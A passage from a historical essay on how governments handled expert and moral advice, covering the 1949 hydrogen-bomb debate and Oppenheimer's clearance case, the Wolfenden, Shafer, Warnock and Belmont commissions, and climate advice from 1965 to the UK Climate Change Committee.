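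Oppenheimer now chaired the committee, and Fermi was a member. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October and heard from diplomats, intelligence staff and senior officers. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of the weapon but could not conclude that the country should refrain from building it.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) began its report by recommending atomic weapons for battlefield use and more nuclear material, so its members were not pacifists. They then explained how the Super would work. An ordinary atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused, probably with the help of tritium, another form that ignites more easily. Because deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more of it, the size of the explosion was limited only by the difficulty of delivering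 the bomb. The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

All eight opposed such an effort. They thought that using the Super would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. They disagreed about whether the American promise not to build it should depend on the Soviet response, so they wrote two annexes.

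Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the Super. They wrote that it might become a weapon of genocide and should never be produced. They argued that building it would not stop the Soviets from doing the same, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also saw holding back as a chance to set some limits on total war by example.

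Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language but recommended a less absolute policy. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to tell the world that starting to develop it was wrong on ethical grounds, while inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought American instruments would probably detect a test if another country cheated.

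In the panel's report of June 1945, Oppenheimer and Fermi had disclaimed competence on political questions and endorsed an attack on a city. But four years later they told the government that it would be wrong even to develop the Super. They also argued on practical grounds that it would do little for American security.

### The case for going ahead

The AEC split three to two against the Super. David Lilienthal, its chairman, sent Truman the commissioners' views on 9 November with the scientists' report attached. In his memorandum, *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission to President Truman* (Lilienthal, 1949), he argued that the Super would not make the country stronger and would convince much of the world that the United States had resigned itself to war. Commissioners Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, a physicist, also opposed it. Smyth admitted he lacked special competence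 to judge such a question and asked for an early review of any decision to hold back. The other two, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about arms control and to build the weapon if that failed.

In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* of 25 November 1949, Strauss wrote that the United States should never be less well armed than a possible enemy, and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. He also doubted that the Kremlin would believe an American promise. He corrected the commission's warning that perhaps ten Supers might pollute the atmosphere dangerously, noting that later studies had put the number at many hundreds. He also quoted the 1945 Scientific Panel, which included Oppenheimer, recommending research on the reactions that the Super would use.

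Other people with access to the government agreed with Strauss. The physicist Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea since 1942, lobbied for it in Washington, as did Lawrence, who had served on the 1945 panel. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the secretary of defense that it "would be intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had the weapon. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to Truman urging a crash programme.

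### The meeting of 31 January 1950

Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him jointly. By mid-January he had told an aide that a further paper from the Joint Chiefs made a lot of sense. The three men met with him for about seven minutes on 31 January. Lilienthal began to explain his reservations, but Truman cut him short. As participants remembered it, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when told they could, he said the United States had no choice.

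Truman ordered less than Strauss wanted. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, summarised in NonProArchive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he told the AEC to establish whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace to the commission and the Department of Defense. Truman's public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) presented the decision as a continuation of work on "all forms of atomic weapons". He also forbade officials to release more information about it without his approval, although the scientists had asked him to declassify enough for the public to understand what was at stake. In March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, Truman made the project much more urgent.

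Nobody had kept the moral argument from Truman this time. He had received the two annexes nearly three months earlier, though how carefully he read them is unknown. He could also choose among rival advisers, as presidents often can, and the ones he preferred had political support. The Cipher Brief's review of Wellerstein's book attributes the decision ultimately to domestic politics and fear that the Soviets would get the weapon first.

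This is some evidence for Moorhouse and MacAskill's view that leaders who hear a sound moral argument may still reject it. The evidence would be stronger if the scientists' argument had been purely moral. But Truman and his critics all wanted the country to be safe from a Soviet attack, and much of their disagreement was about what Stalin would do.

### Would Stalin have held back?

The best evidence on how Stalin would have responded to American restraint comes from Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and who later won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending human rights. In his memoirs, published in 1990, he wrote that Stalin already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing would have stopped him from pursuing it. He thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have exploited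 it.

The dates support him. Sakharov joined a Soviet group working on the hydrogen bomb in 1948, more than a year before Truman's decision. The Soviet government did order faster development on 26 February 1950, within four weeks of Truman's announcement. This suggests that the American decision affected the pace of Soviet work, but not that the Soviets would have stopped if Truman had decided against the bomb.

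Sakharov's testimony weakens the case for Fermi and Rabi's proposal more than the case for the majority's, because a mutual pledge needed a Soviet leader willing to keep it. The majority had thought the Soviets might go ahead regardless and argued that atomic bombs would be enough to deter them. The nuclear physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, defended that position in his article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He judged the committee basically correct and thought the United States was far enough ahead in nuclear technology to risk the Soviets not showing similar restraint.

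The United States exploded its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, with a force of about ten million tons of TNT. That same month it tested an ordinary atomic bomb of 500,000 tons, powerful enough to destroy the centre of any Soviet city. The Soviets tested a weapon that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The American majority had called it "by no means certain" that the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb within a decade, which looks complacent in hindsight. But that mistake does not undermine York's argument, which depends on what the Soviets could have done with a temporary monopoly. Strauss and the Joint Chiefs feared that the Soviets would use it to intimidate others, and no one can test that fear now.

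Better intelligence about the Soviet programme would probably have made Truman more determined to build the hydrogen bomb. It would not have addressed the committee's objection that a bomb useful mainly for killing whole populations was wrong in itself. Not all the scientists held to that objection. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and Oppenheimer later testified that it was "technically so sweet" that one could not argue about it. His opposition in 1949 had evidently rested partly on doubts that the weapon would work.

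### Oppenheimer's clearance

Strauss became chairman of the AEC in 1953. That December President Dwight Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secret information while they investigated him. Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the AEC's general manager, set out the charges in a letter. Most of them concerned Oppenheimer's past association with Communists, but Nichols also accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb on moral and other grounds, and of continuing to oppose it after Truman's decision.

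A three-man board heard the case over Oppenheimer's security clearance in the spring of 1954. Rabi, who had signed the stronger moral annex, listed what Oppenheimer had achieved for the country and asked the board, "what more do you want, mermaids?" Teller testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. In June, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway, the AEC upheld the result by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting.

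The commissioners in the majority denied that they were punishing Oppenheimer for his opinions. They based their decision on his associations and on defects in his character. The second charge had some basis, since he admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviets. But the government had known about most of this for years and had kept taking his advice. The FBI had also tapped his telephone and passed on what he discussed with his lawyers, and Strauss used the information against him.

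Other scientists could see that an adviser who gave an unwelcome opinion might later have to defend his whole life before a security board. No one can count how many of them softened their advice as a result. The Oppenheimer case also hurt Strauss, as it was one reason the Senate refused to confirm him as secretary of commerce in 1959.

Oppenheimer never advised the government on secret matters again, and he died in 1967. On 16 December 2022 the secretary of energy, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the 1954 decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and that the process had been biased and unfair, but she did not reconsider whether he should have kept his clearance.

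## Commissions on homosexuality, cannabis, embryos and human experiments, 1954–1990

The physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had been asked about weapons policy, and raised moral objections in their answer. But between 1954 and 1982, Britain and the United States appointed four commissions to advise on explicitly moral questions.

| Commission | Mandate | Members | Main recommendations | Result |
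|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfenden Committee (UK), reported 1957 | The law on homosexual offences and prostitution | 15, including MPs, doctors, lawyers and clergy | Legalise private sex between men aged 21 or over; punish street soliciting more heavily | Soliciting law in 1959; sex between men legal in 1967 |
| Shafer Commission (US), reported 1972 | Marijuana, then drug use in general | 13: nine chosen by the president and four from Congress | End criminal penalties for personal possession | No federal law |
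| Warnock Committee (UK), reported 1984 | Infertility treatment and embryo research | 16, including doctors, lawyers, a theologian and one embryologist | Allow licensed embryo research for 14 days; ban commercial surrogacy agencies | Surrogacy law in 1985; embryo law in 1990 |
| National Commission (US), 1974–79 | The ethics of research on people | 11, of whom at most five could be researchers | Three ethical principles; stronger review of experiments | Revised federal rules in 1981 |

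Ministers may appoint a commission because they are unsure what to do and open to persuasion, because they have already decided and want a respected body to endorse the decision, or because they want to avoid deciding for a year or two. The best clues to which of these applies are what the ministers wanted beforehand, which recommendations they acted on first, and whether legislators later voted differently.

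### The Wolfenden Committee

In the early 1950s British law punished all sex between men, even in private. Convictions had risen sharply since the war, and in 1954 a court imprisoned Lord Montagu of Beaulieu and the journalist Peter Wildeblood. Derry's *The Wolfenden Report, homosexuality and women* recounts that Winston Churchill, then prime minister, favoured censoring press reports of such cases. David Maxwell Fyfe, the home secretary, wanted a committee on street prostitution and reluctantly added homosexuality to its task. The MP Robert Boothby later recalled Fyfe telling him that he did not intend to go down in history as the man who made sodomy legal.

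Fyfe appointed the committee in August 1954, with John Wolfenden, the vice-chancellor of Reading University, as chairman. As a departmental committee, it could meet in private, whereas a Royal Commission would have sat in public. Gleeson (2017), in *Homosexual Law Reform in the Parliament of the United Kingdom*, reports that it spent 62 days interviewing witnesses. Wildeblood and two other homosexual men gave evidence, but no one who had worked as a prostitute did.

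The committee decided that the criminal law should preserve public order and decency and protect people from injury and exploitation. It considered private morality and immorality beyond those aims "not the law's business". It therefore recommended legalising private sex between consenting men from the age of 21. According to the Human Dignity Trust's *Wolfenden Report*, the committee also rejected the idea that homosexuality was a disease. Only one member, the former Scottish prosecutor James Adair, opposed the main recommendation.

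The historian Jeffrey Weeks notes that most of the others found homosexual behaviour distasteful. Gleeson found that Wolfenden himself had lobbied for buggery to remain a crime even between consenting adults in private. Derry argues that the committee expected legalisation to make homosexuality less visible, because newspapers would have fewer trials to report.

The committee applied the same principle to prostitution and reached a harsher result. Selling sex was already legal, but soliciting took place in the street, where the committee thought the law should protect ordinary citizens from affront. It recommended raising the penalties for soliciting and making the offence easier to prove. The principle was less neutral than it looked, since it treated affront to respectable people as a kind of harm. The committee also blamed the women who sold sex on the street rather than the men who bought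 it. Feminist organisations told the committee they objected to this double standard, but it did not follow their advice.

### One report, two outcomes

The government had wanted action against street prostitution from the start, and the Street Offences Act became law in July 1959, less than two years after the committee's report. Legalising sex between men took almost ten years. R. A. Butler, home secretary since January 1957, told the Commons in May 1958 that he would not decide until the public had had the fullest chance to express its opinion (Hansard, 1958). That November he invited MPs to "take note" of the report and suggested that the delay so far might have been useful. In December 1959 he called legislation on homosexuality premature and said it was too early even for another debate (Hansard, 1959).

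In a later debate (Hansard, 1966), a sponsor of reform pointed out that Butler and his successor, Henry Brooke, had never called the committee's recommendations undesirable, only ahead of public opinion. Their caution left homosexual men at risk of prison in the 1960s. Hilton Young had taken a similar position in 1934, when he accepted the Brock Committee's advice on sterilisation but feared the reaction to a bill. In that case, caution spared disabled people.

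Ministers were not solely to blame for the delay, because in June 1960 the Commons voted 213 to 99 against a motion calling for early action. In February 1966 it voted 164 to 107 for a reform bill, but the bill fell when the prime minister called an election. The Labour MP Leo Abse then introduced another, which the home secretary, Roy Jenkins, supported, and it passed in July 1967. Fyfe, by then in the House of Lords as Lord Kilmuir, had opposed the reform recommended by the committee he had set up.

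### Devlin and Hart on the enforcement of morals

During the delay, two lawyers argued over whether the committee's principle was sound. In a 1959 lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*, the judge Patrick Devlin pointed out that the criminal law already punished some private acts between consenting adults, including incest and killing someone at their own request, which counted as murder. He concluded that the law does enforce morality and is right to do so. He argued that shared moral beliefs hold a society together, so the state may defend them as it defends itself against treason. But he thought the law should step in only when ordinary people, such as jurors, would feel real disgust at an act even after considering it calmly.

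H. L. A. Hart, the professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, replied that year and later at greater length in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He agreed that no society could survive without some shared rules, such as those against violence. But he argued that Devlin had no evidence that a society would fall apart if it tolerated unconventional sexual behaviour, and compared this fear to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. If Devlin meant instead that a society consists of its current moral code, then any change to the code would "destroy" the society by definition, and nobody would have reason to fear it.

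Hart explained the rule against killing a friend who consents as a way of protecting people from their own decisions. This answered Devlin's example, but someone could also defend the ban on homosexuality as protecting adults from themselves. Devlin raised this objection, asking why the state should protect people's physical welfare but not their moral welfare.

Part of the disagreement was about whether a society would disintegrate if it stopped punishing private sex between consenting men. France had not punished it since 1791 and had not disintegrated. The rest was about how much other people's disgust should count against a man's freedom, which the French example could not settle.

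It is hard to tell how far the argument influenced MPs. Abse, who had eccentric views derived from Freud, asked them to consider how to "reduce the number of faulty males in the community". He presented legalisation as a way to concentrate on prevention instead of punishment. An MP could support it for that reason without accepting that private morality was none of the law's business.

The committee shaped the law Parliament eventually passed. The 1967 act adopted its proposed age limit of 21, although the age of consent for other sexual activity was 16. Parliament lowered the limit to 18 in 1994 and equalised the ages only in 2000. Legislators, however, made the reform narrower than the committee had intended. The committee had assumed that "in private" would mean the same for two men as for a man and a woman, but under the act two men were not in private if a third person was present, and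 courts later applied this strictly. The act covered only England and Wales. Scotland followed in 1980 and Northern Ireland in 1982.

On prostitution, the committee mostly helped the government justify a decision it already wanted to make. On homosexuality, it let ministers delay a decision, whether or not Fyfe intended this. It probably changed some minds as well, but the swing between 1960 and 1966 is weak evidence of that, because the 1964 election had replaced many of the MPs. Charles V had similarly acted on only part of Las Casas's advice, licensing the slave imports without freeing the Indigenous workers.

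### The Shafer Commission

Congress created the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse in the Comprehensive Drug Abuse Prevention and Control Act of 1970. The act also sorted drugs into five schedules and placed marijuana in Schedule I, the strictest, alongside heroin. A senior health official had recommended keeping it there at least until research already under way was finished, so the commission was examining a question that was still unsettled.

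NORML's *50 Years Ago, Congress’ Own Expert Commission Demanded They Repeal Marijuana Prohibition* (2022) states that President Richard Nixon chose nine of the commission's members. NORML campaigns for legalisation and has an interest in stressing this, but the law did give him those nine appointments. His chairman was Raymond Shafer, a former Republican governor of Pennsylvania. A veteran of the commission recalls in *America’s Drug Policy* that the government was then fighting a war in Vietnam and a war on drugs at home. The two often seemed connected because so many people associated drug use with antiwar protests.

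At a news conference on 1 May 1971, before the commission had reported, Nixon said he would not follow its advice if it recommended legalising marijuana. Tapes from his office show him trying to influence the result. The campaign group Common Sense for Drug Policy (CSDP) published transcripts of them in 2002. On 26 May 1971 Nixon told his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that he wanted a ferocious public statement against marijuana, and complained that the people campaigning to legalise it were Jewish. In a conversation that CSDP dates to 9 September, he warned Shafer that a report at odds with Congress, public opinion and the administration's plans would make the commission look bad.

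Shafer delivered the report anyway, on 22 March 1972. The commission had ordered dozens of studies, including a national survey which suggested that about 24 million Americans had tried marijuana. It considered what society should aim for separately from which laws would achieve that aim (National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse, 1972). It weighed whether society should approve of marijuana use, eliminate it, discourage it or stay neutral, and chose discouragement.

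Given that aim, the commission thought criminal penalties for possession were excessive, because the drug's harm did not justify condemning users so severely and enforcement meant intruding on private life. It recommended that possession for personal use, and giving away small amounts, should no longer be offences. Growing marijuana and selling it for profit would remain crimes, and police could seize the drug in public places. Like the Wolfenden Committee, it wanted to keep the criminal law out of private conduct without approving of the conduct.

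The commission gave Nixon advice about ends, telling him that his aim of eliminating marijuana use was the wrong one. Two days after receiving the report, he told reporters that he had read it and disagreed, because he did not think criminal justice could work if something was half legal and half illegal. The objection was serious, since under the commission's proposal buyers could legally possess a drug that nobody could legally sell them. But it cannot have been his deciding reason, because he had announced his refusal ten months before the commission finished its work.

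NORML (2012) counts more than 21.5 million marijuana arrests in the following four decades. Nixon's decision did not cause most of them, because state and local police enforce their own states' laws. The commission had more influence on those laws. Oregon removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts in 1973, and ten more states had eased theirs by the end of 1978. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter asked Congress to decriminalise possession of up to an ounce under federal law, but Congress did not do so.

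Federal law has recently loosened, but not in the way the commission recommended. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved state-licensed medical marijuana and marijuana-based medicines approved by the Food and Drug Administration to Schedule III, a less restrictive category. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I while the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) held a hearing on whether to move it as well. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reported on 6 November that both sides had submitted their closing arguments and were waiting for the judge. Even if the proposal succeeds, possessing marijuana for recreational use will remain a federal offence, because Schedule III drugs are legal only for people authorised to have them.

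Of the four commissions, Shafer's had the least effect on the ruler it advised. If Nixon appointed its members to justify his policy, the plan failed, because they examined the evidence and disagreed with him. The episode shows that a ruler can get candid advice from people he picked and pressured, and may still not act on it. Because cannabis policy is still disputed, this is not a clear case of a president refusing good advice.

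### How the Warnock Committee reached 14 days

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. IVF creates embryos outside the body, often more than the patient needs, and no British law governed what scientists could do with the rest. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend policies and safeguards for the new techniques.

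Some people believed that a fertilised egg had the same right to life as a child, while others believed it had no more claim to protection than any other human tissue. Compromise looked impossible. Warnock's committee asked how it was right to treat the embryo, and chose not to rule on when a human life or a person begins. It concluded that the law should give the embryo some protection, but not absolute protection.

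The Warnock committee then had to decide how long embryos could be grown in the lab. Warnock knew nothing about embryology when she started, according to the Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab*, and relied heavily on the developmental biologist Anne McLaren. About two weeks after fertilisation, a groove called the primitive streak appears in the embryo and marks where the body will form. Until then, the embryo can still split into identical twins, which is a reason to doubt that it is already a single individual. At that stage it also has no nervous system, so it cannot feel pain.

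These facts did not determine one exact day, and the committee's report lists several proposals from medical bodies. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop. The British Medical Association preferred 14, while the Medical Research Council wanted research to stop when the embryo would have finished implanting in the womb. An American ethics board had proposed 14 days in 1979, though the United States never made it law. Warnock wanted a number of days rather than a stage of development, so that nobody could argue about whether a laboratory had exceeded the limit.

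The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14 day rule* notes that the committee did not claim that an embryo acquires moral status on the fourteenth day. With the limit, the committee allowed some research while recognising how many people objected to it. Critics on either side could fairly complain that the limit did not rest on a principle. Experimenting on embryos for 13 days is as wrong as for 15 if they deserve protection from the moment of fertilisation, and the limit came too early if nothing without a nervous system can be wronged. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos, and four more objected to creating embryos specifically for research.

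### From a near ban to the act of 1990

As with the Wolfenden Committee, the government first acted on the recommendation that caused it least trouble. Warnock's committee had recommended outlawing commercial surrogacy agencies, and Parliament did so within a year. A speaker in the Commons later recalled unanimous agreement on this (Hansard, 1990).

Embryo research nearly became a crime in the same year. Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP and former Conservative, introduced a bill that would have allowed doctors to create embryos only to help a particular woman have a child. In February 1985 it passed its first main vote by 238 to 66. Its opponents had too few votes to defeat it, so they used parliamentary procedure to delay it until it ran out of time.

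The government then consulted the public and in 1987 published a plan for legislation with two alternative clauses on embryo research, one banning it and one permitting it under licence. Scientists and patients campaigned in the meantime. Doctors and research bodies set up a voluntary licensing system, which showed that regulation could work, and researchers began testing embryos to help couples avoid passing on serious inherited diseases. In April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to permit research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, passed that November, banned keeping a research embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first.

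Some of the change between the two votes came from higher turnout. Only 304 MPs voted on Powell's bill, which came up on a Friday, when many go home to their constituencies. But 238 MPs supported his ban, and only 193 opposed research in 1990 even though far more voted, so the campaign probably persuaded some MPs as well as bringing out more supporters of research. Of the four commissions, Warnock's is the most likely to have changed legislators' minds, though campaigners helped a great deal. The commission gave supporters of research a definite limit to defend, and the campaigners brought forward patients who stood to benefit.

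The government's delay also helped, because it gave the committee's supporters time to make their case while embryo research continued. If ministers had introduced a bill in early 1985, the committee's recommendation might well have lost. By contrast, Butler's delay over homosexuality had meant that men went on being punished for another decade. Ministers may not have foreseen that waiting would help the committee, and they had an obvious reason to put off a subject that divided their own party.

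### Proposals to extend the limit

For decades the 14-day rule barely restricted scientists, because no one could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. Researchers got close in 2016. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics now reports that laboratories are destroying embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because their methods have reached a limit.

Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), has recommended extending the limit on embryo research from 14 days to a maximum of 28. Scientists would need permission case by case to go beyond 14 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Supporters hope to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders, since very little is known about the third and fourth weeks of development. HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson,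 acknowledged that only Parliament can make the change. Parliament would also have to rewrite the clause on the primitive streak, which would otherwise still end most research at about two weeks.

A member of Warnock's committee, writing for the Progress Educational Trust, explained why extending the limit could vindicate the rule's original opponents, who had warned that allowing any research would lead to more and more of it. Supporters used to answer that the limit had held for decades. Opponents can now reply that it held only because no one was able to break it, and that scientists asked for a new limit as soon as they could break the old one.

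This objection raises a difficulty for both the committee's method and the proposal. If the limit was a compromise among the views people held in 1984, it is reasonable to negotiate another when the benefits change. But people who accepted 14 days because they thought the limit was permanent would have reason to feel misled. The Nuffield Council has held a citizens' summit with more than 100 participants to find out what the public thinks now, and planned to publish its final report in autumn 2026.

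### The National Commission and the Belmont Report

In 1972 a newspaper revealed that the US Public Health Service had been studying about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, for forty years without treating them. Researchers had not told the men that they had syphilis, and had kept them from getting penicillin after it became the standard treatment. Congress responded with the National Research Act of July 1974, which created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Kenneth Ryan, a Boston obstetrician, chaired it.

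The act required the commission to identify the basic ethical principles that should govern research on people, and to recommend rules for research on fetuses, children, prisoners and psychiatric patients. Duane Alexander, a paediatrician, recalled in an oral history for the federal health department (HHS) that before joining the commission's staff he had helped the government's medical research agency prepare its own positions on several of these subjects.

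The commission set out its principles in *The Belmont Report* (1979), which takes its name from the conference centre in Maryland where the members had met to discuss them. There are three, each with a practical consequence:

- Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Researchers must therefore obtain informed consent.
- Beneficence means avoiding unnecessary harm and seeking the greatest possible benefit. Researchers must weigh an experiment's risks against what it might achieve.
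- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Researchers must not choose subjects merely because they are poor, powerless or easy to reach.

The Tuskegee study had violated all three principles. Other cases were harder, because the principles could conflict or a single principle could support opposite conclusions. The commission gave the example of prisoners. Respect for persons seems to require letting them volunteer for an experiment like anyone else. But life in prison may put so much pressure on them that their consent means little, and then respect requires protecting them.

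Commissioners with different religious and philosophical views would reach the same conclusion about a particular kind of experiment, then give incompatible reasons for it. Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for the commission, described this in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). For a similar reason, Warnock's committee avoided the question of when a person begins. In both countries, advisers made more progress by asking what the law should allow than by trying to settle the underlying theory.

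The National Commission worked out the details of a reform that the government had already accepted in general, which helps to explain why the government adopted so many of its recommendations. In May 1974, six weeks before Congress created the commission, the health department had issued regulations requiring committees to review experiments. After Tuskegee, hardly anyone in public life defended the old practices. Scientists had more to lose from the reform than government officials did, and the law kept them in a minority on the commission.

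### The duty to answer

The 1974 act also required the health secretary to publish each of the commission's recommendations, allow the public to comment, and then either act on it or publish the reasons for refusing. Congress put a similar duty in the law governing the commission's successor. Under the U.S. Code's *Duties of Commission*, an agency had 180 days after publishing a recommendation to decide whether the proposed action was appropriate. If it refused, it had to give an "adequate statement of the reasons".

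The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research wanted to strengthen institutional review boards, the local committees that must approve an experiment before it begins. In November 1978 the department published the commission's report, *Institutional Review Boards* (1978), invited comments until 29 January 1979, and announced that it intended to issue final rules afterwards. The duty produced this prompt public response, but the department did not issue the rules until January 1981.

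The department did not always complete its regulations. In 1978 it followed the commission's advice and proposed regulations for research on people in psychiatric institutions, but it never finished them. Officials could meet much of their legal duty by agreeing that something should be done, and the law did not require them to finish the regulations.

The duty and its legal deadline also had little to do with the success of the Belmont Report, the commission's most famous work. The commission recommended specific actions in most of its reports, but in this one it asked only that the department adopt the whole text as a statement of policy. Universities and hospitals later cited the report in their own commitments to the government. It spread because people who ran and reviewed experiments found it useful.

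The successor commission soon found that federal agencies were following different rules. Its first report on the problem, published in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Protection of Human Subjects* (1982), recommended that they all adopt a common set based on that department's rules. The agencies had 180 days to reply, but they did not issue their shared regulations, known as the Common Rule, until 1991.

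A duty to answer advisers would have made little difference to Nixon, who gave his reasons in public without being asked. It might have made more difference to Butler, who told Parliament for two years that it was too early to act on the Wolfenden Committee's advice about homosexuality and never had to state whether he thought the committee was right. Similarly, after the HFEA proposed a wider reform of the 1990 act in 2023, supporters of reform complained in a PoliticsHome article that the government had still not formally replied.

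## Scientific advice on climate change, 1965–2026

Since 2009 British governments have had to answer their climate advisers in writing every year, much as the American health secretary had to answer the National Commission in the 1970s. These replies make climate change the best-documented case of advice on a long-run question. Much of the carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas stays in the air for centuries, so many of the people it will harm have not been born. In the United Nations climate convention of 1992, nearly every country agreed that it should protect the climate "for the benefit of present and future generations". That promise is the standard used here to judge the advice, although the earliest reports came before it.

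### What presidents heard in 1965 and 1979

In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson released *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report on pollution by the President's Science Advisory Committee. Five scientists led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle wrote its appendix on carbon dioxide. The gas lets sunlight through but absorbs heat rising from the ground, so more of it should warm the lower air. Measurements in Hawaii and at the South Pole showed that the amount in the atmosphere had risen by 1.36% in five years, and that about half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was staying there.

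Revelle's group expected carbon dioxide in 2000 to be about 25% above its nineteenth-century level, within a range of 14% to 30%. The actual increase was roughly 30%, at the top of their range. An article reposted by the Bay Planning Coalition (2015) calls the estimate on target because carbon dioxide rose 15.5%, but it measures that rise from 1965 instead of the nineteenth century.

They were much less sure about temperature. A 25% increase in carbon dioxide might warm the surface by anything from 0.6°C to 4°C, depending on how much extra water vapour the air held, and they suspected that these figures were too high. By 2000 the world was about 0.8°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, which is within the range, but a range that wide would have included most plausible outcomes.

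The appendix recommended more measurement and better computer models. The only remedies it discussed were deliberate changes to the climate. Small reflective particles spread over the oceans could send sunlight back into space, at a cost of perhaps $500 million a year, and seeding high clouds might also counteract some effects of the extra carbon dioxide. These advisers did not suggest burning less fuel, so Johnson did not reject any advice from them to cut emissions. In his covering letter, he asked departments to consider the report's recommendations and called for more scientists and engineers to work on pollution.

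In 1979 President Jimmy Carter's science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust forecasts of warming. Nine scientists, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days in July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, examined what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled, without trying to predict how much fuel people would burn. Doubling would directly add about four watts of heating per square metre. Warmer air would then hold more moisture, which also traps heat. The scientists looked for effects that might cancel the warming, such as thicker cloud, and found none strong enough. They estimated 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C.

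The Charney group's estimate of about 3°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide has held up well. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, also gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Nicholls (2019), in *The Charney Report*, ranks the group's Woods Hole meeting with the Moon landing as an anniversary worth marking. The group also thought that carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fuel use kept growing by 4% a year. Fuel use grew more slowly, and by the mid-2020s carbon dioxide was about 50% above its pre-industrial level.

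The most useful warning for a politician was that the oceans would at first absorb so much heat that the warming might lag decades behind its cause. By the time anyone noticed it, much more would be unavoidable. Charney and colleagues did not recommend a policy, though the meteorologist Verner Suomi wrote in the foreword to their report, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

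Congress asked for a fuller study in 1980, and the Academy published one in 1983 under the physicist William Nierenberg. The report projected similar warming but, on the evidence then available, advised against moving away from fossil fuels. The historian Naomi Oreskes and her co-authors argue that Nierenberg played down the danger to suit President Ronald Reagan's government, while his defenders reply that the report reflected what most of the panel thought. Either way, Reagan could do nothing about emissions and still be following the Academy's advice. During the first two decades, the United States failed to act as much because of what advisers left unsaid as because presidents would not listen.

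### How British ministers answered the Climate Change Committee

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts. It recommends the level of each "carbon budget", a legal cap on the country's emissions over five years. It also reports to Parliament every year on progress, with recommendations that ministers must answer within about three months.

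While the law was in draft, one parliamentary committee wanted to make the advice binding, like the decisions of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee. Others replied that climate policy involved larger choices that elected politicians should answer for. The advice was not made binding, but the Act requires ministers to publish their reasons if they set a budget at a different level from the recommended one.

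*The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) compared 592 of the UK Climate Change Committee's recommendations from 2009 to 2020 with the government's replies. The full counts are in the doctoral thesis behind the article, *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020* (Dudley, 2023). "Adaptation" here means preparing for the effects of warming, such as floods and heatwaves.

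| Government's reply | Cutting emissions | Adaptation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in full | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Partly or implicitly accepted | 100 | 22 | 122 |
| Non-committal | 153 | 26 | 179 |
| Partly or implicitly rejected | 209 | 48 | 257 |
| Rejected in full | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| All replies | 484 | 108 | 592 |

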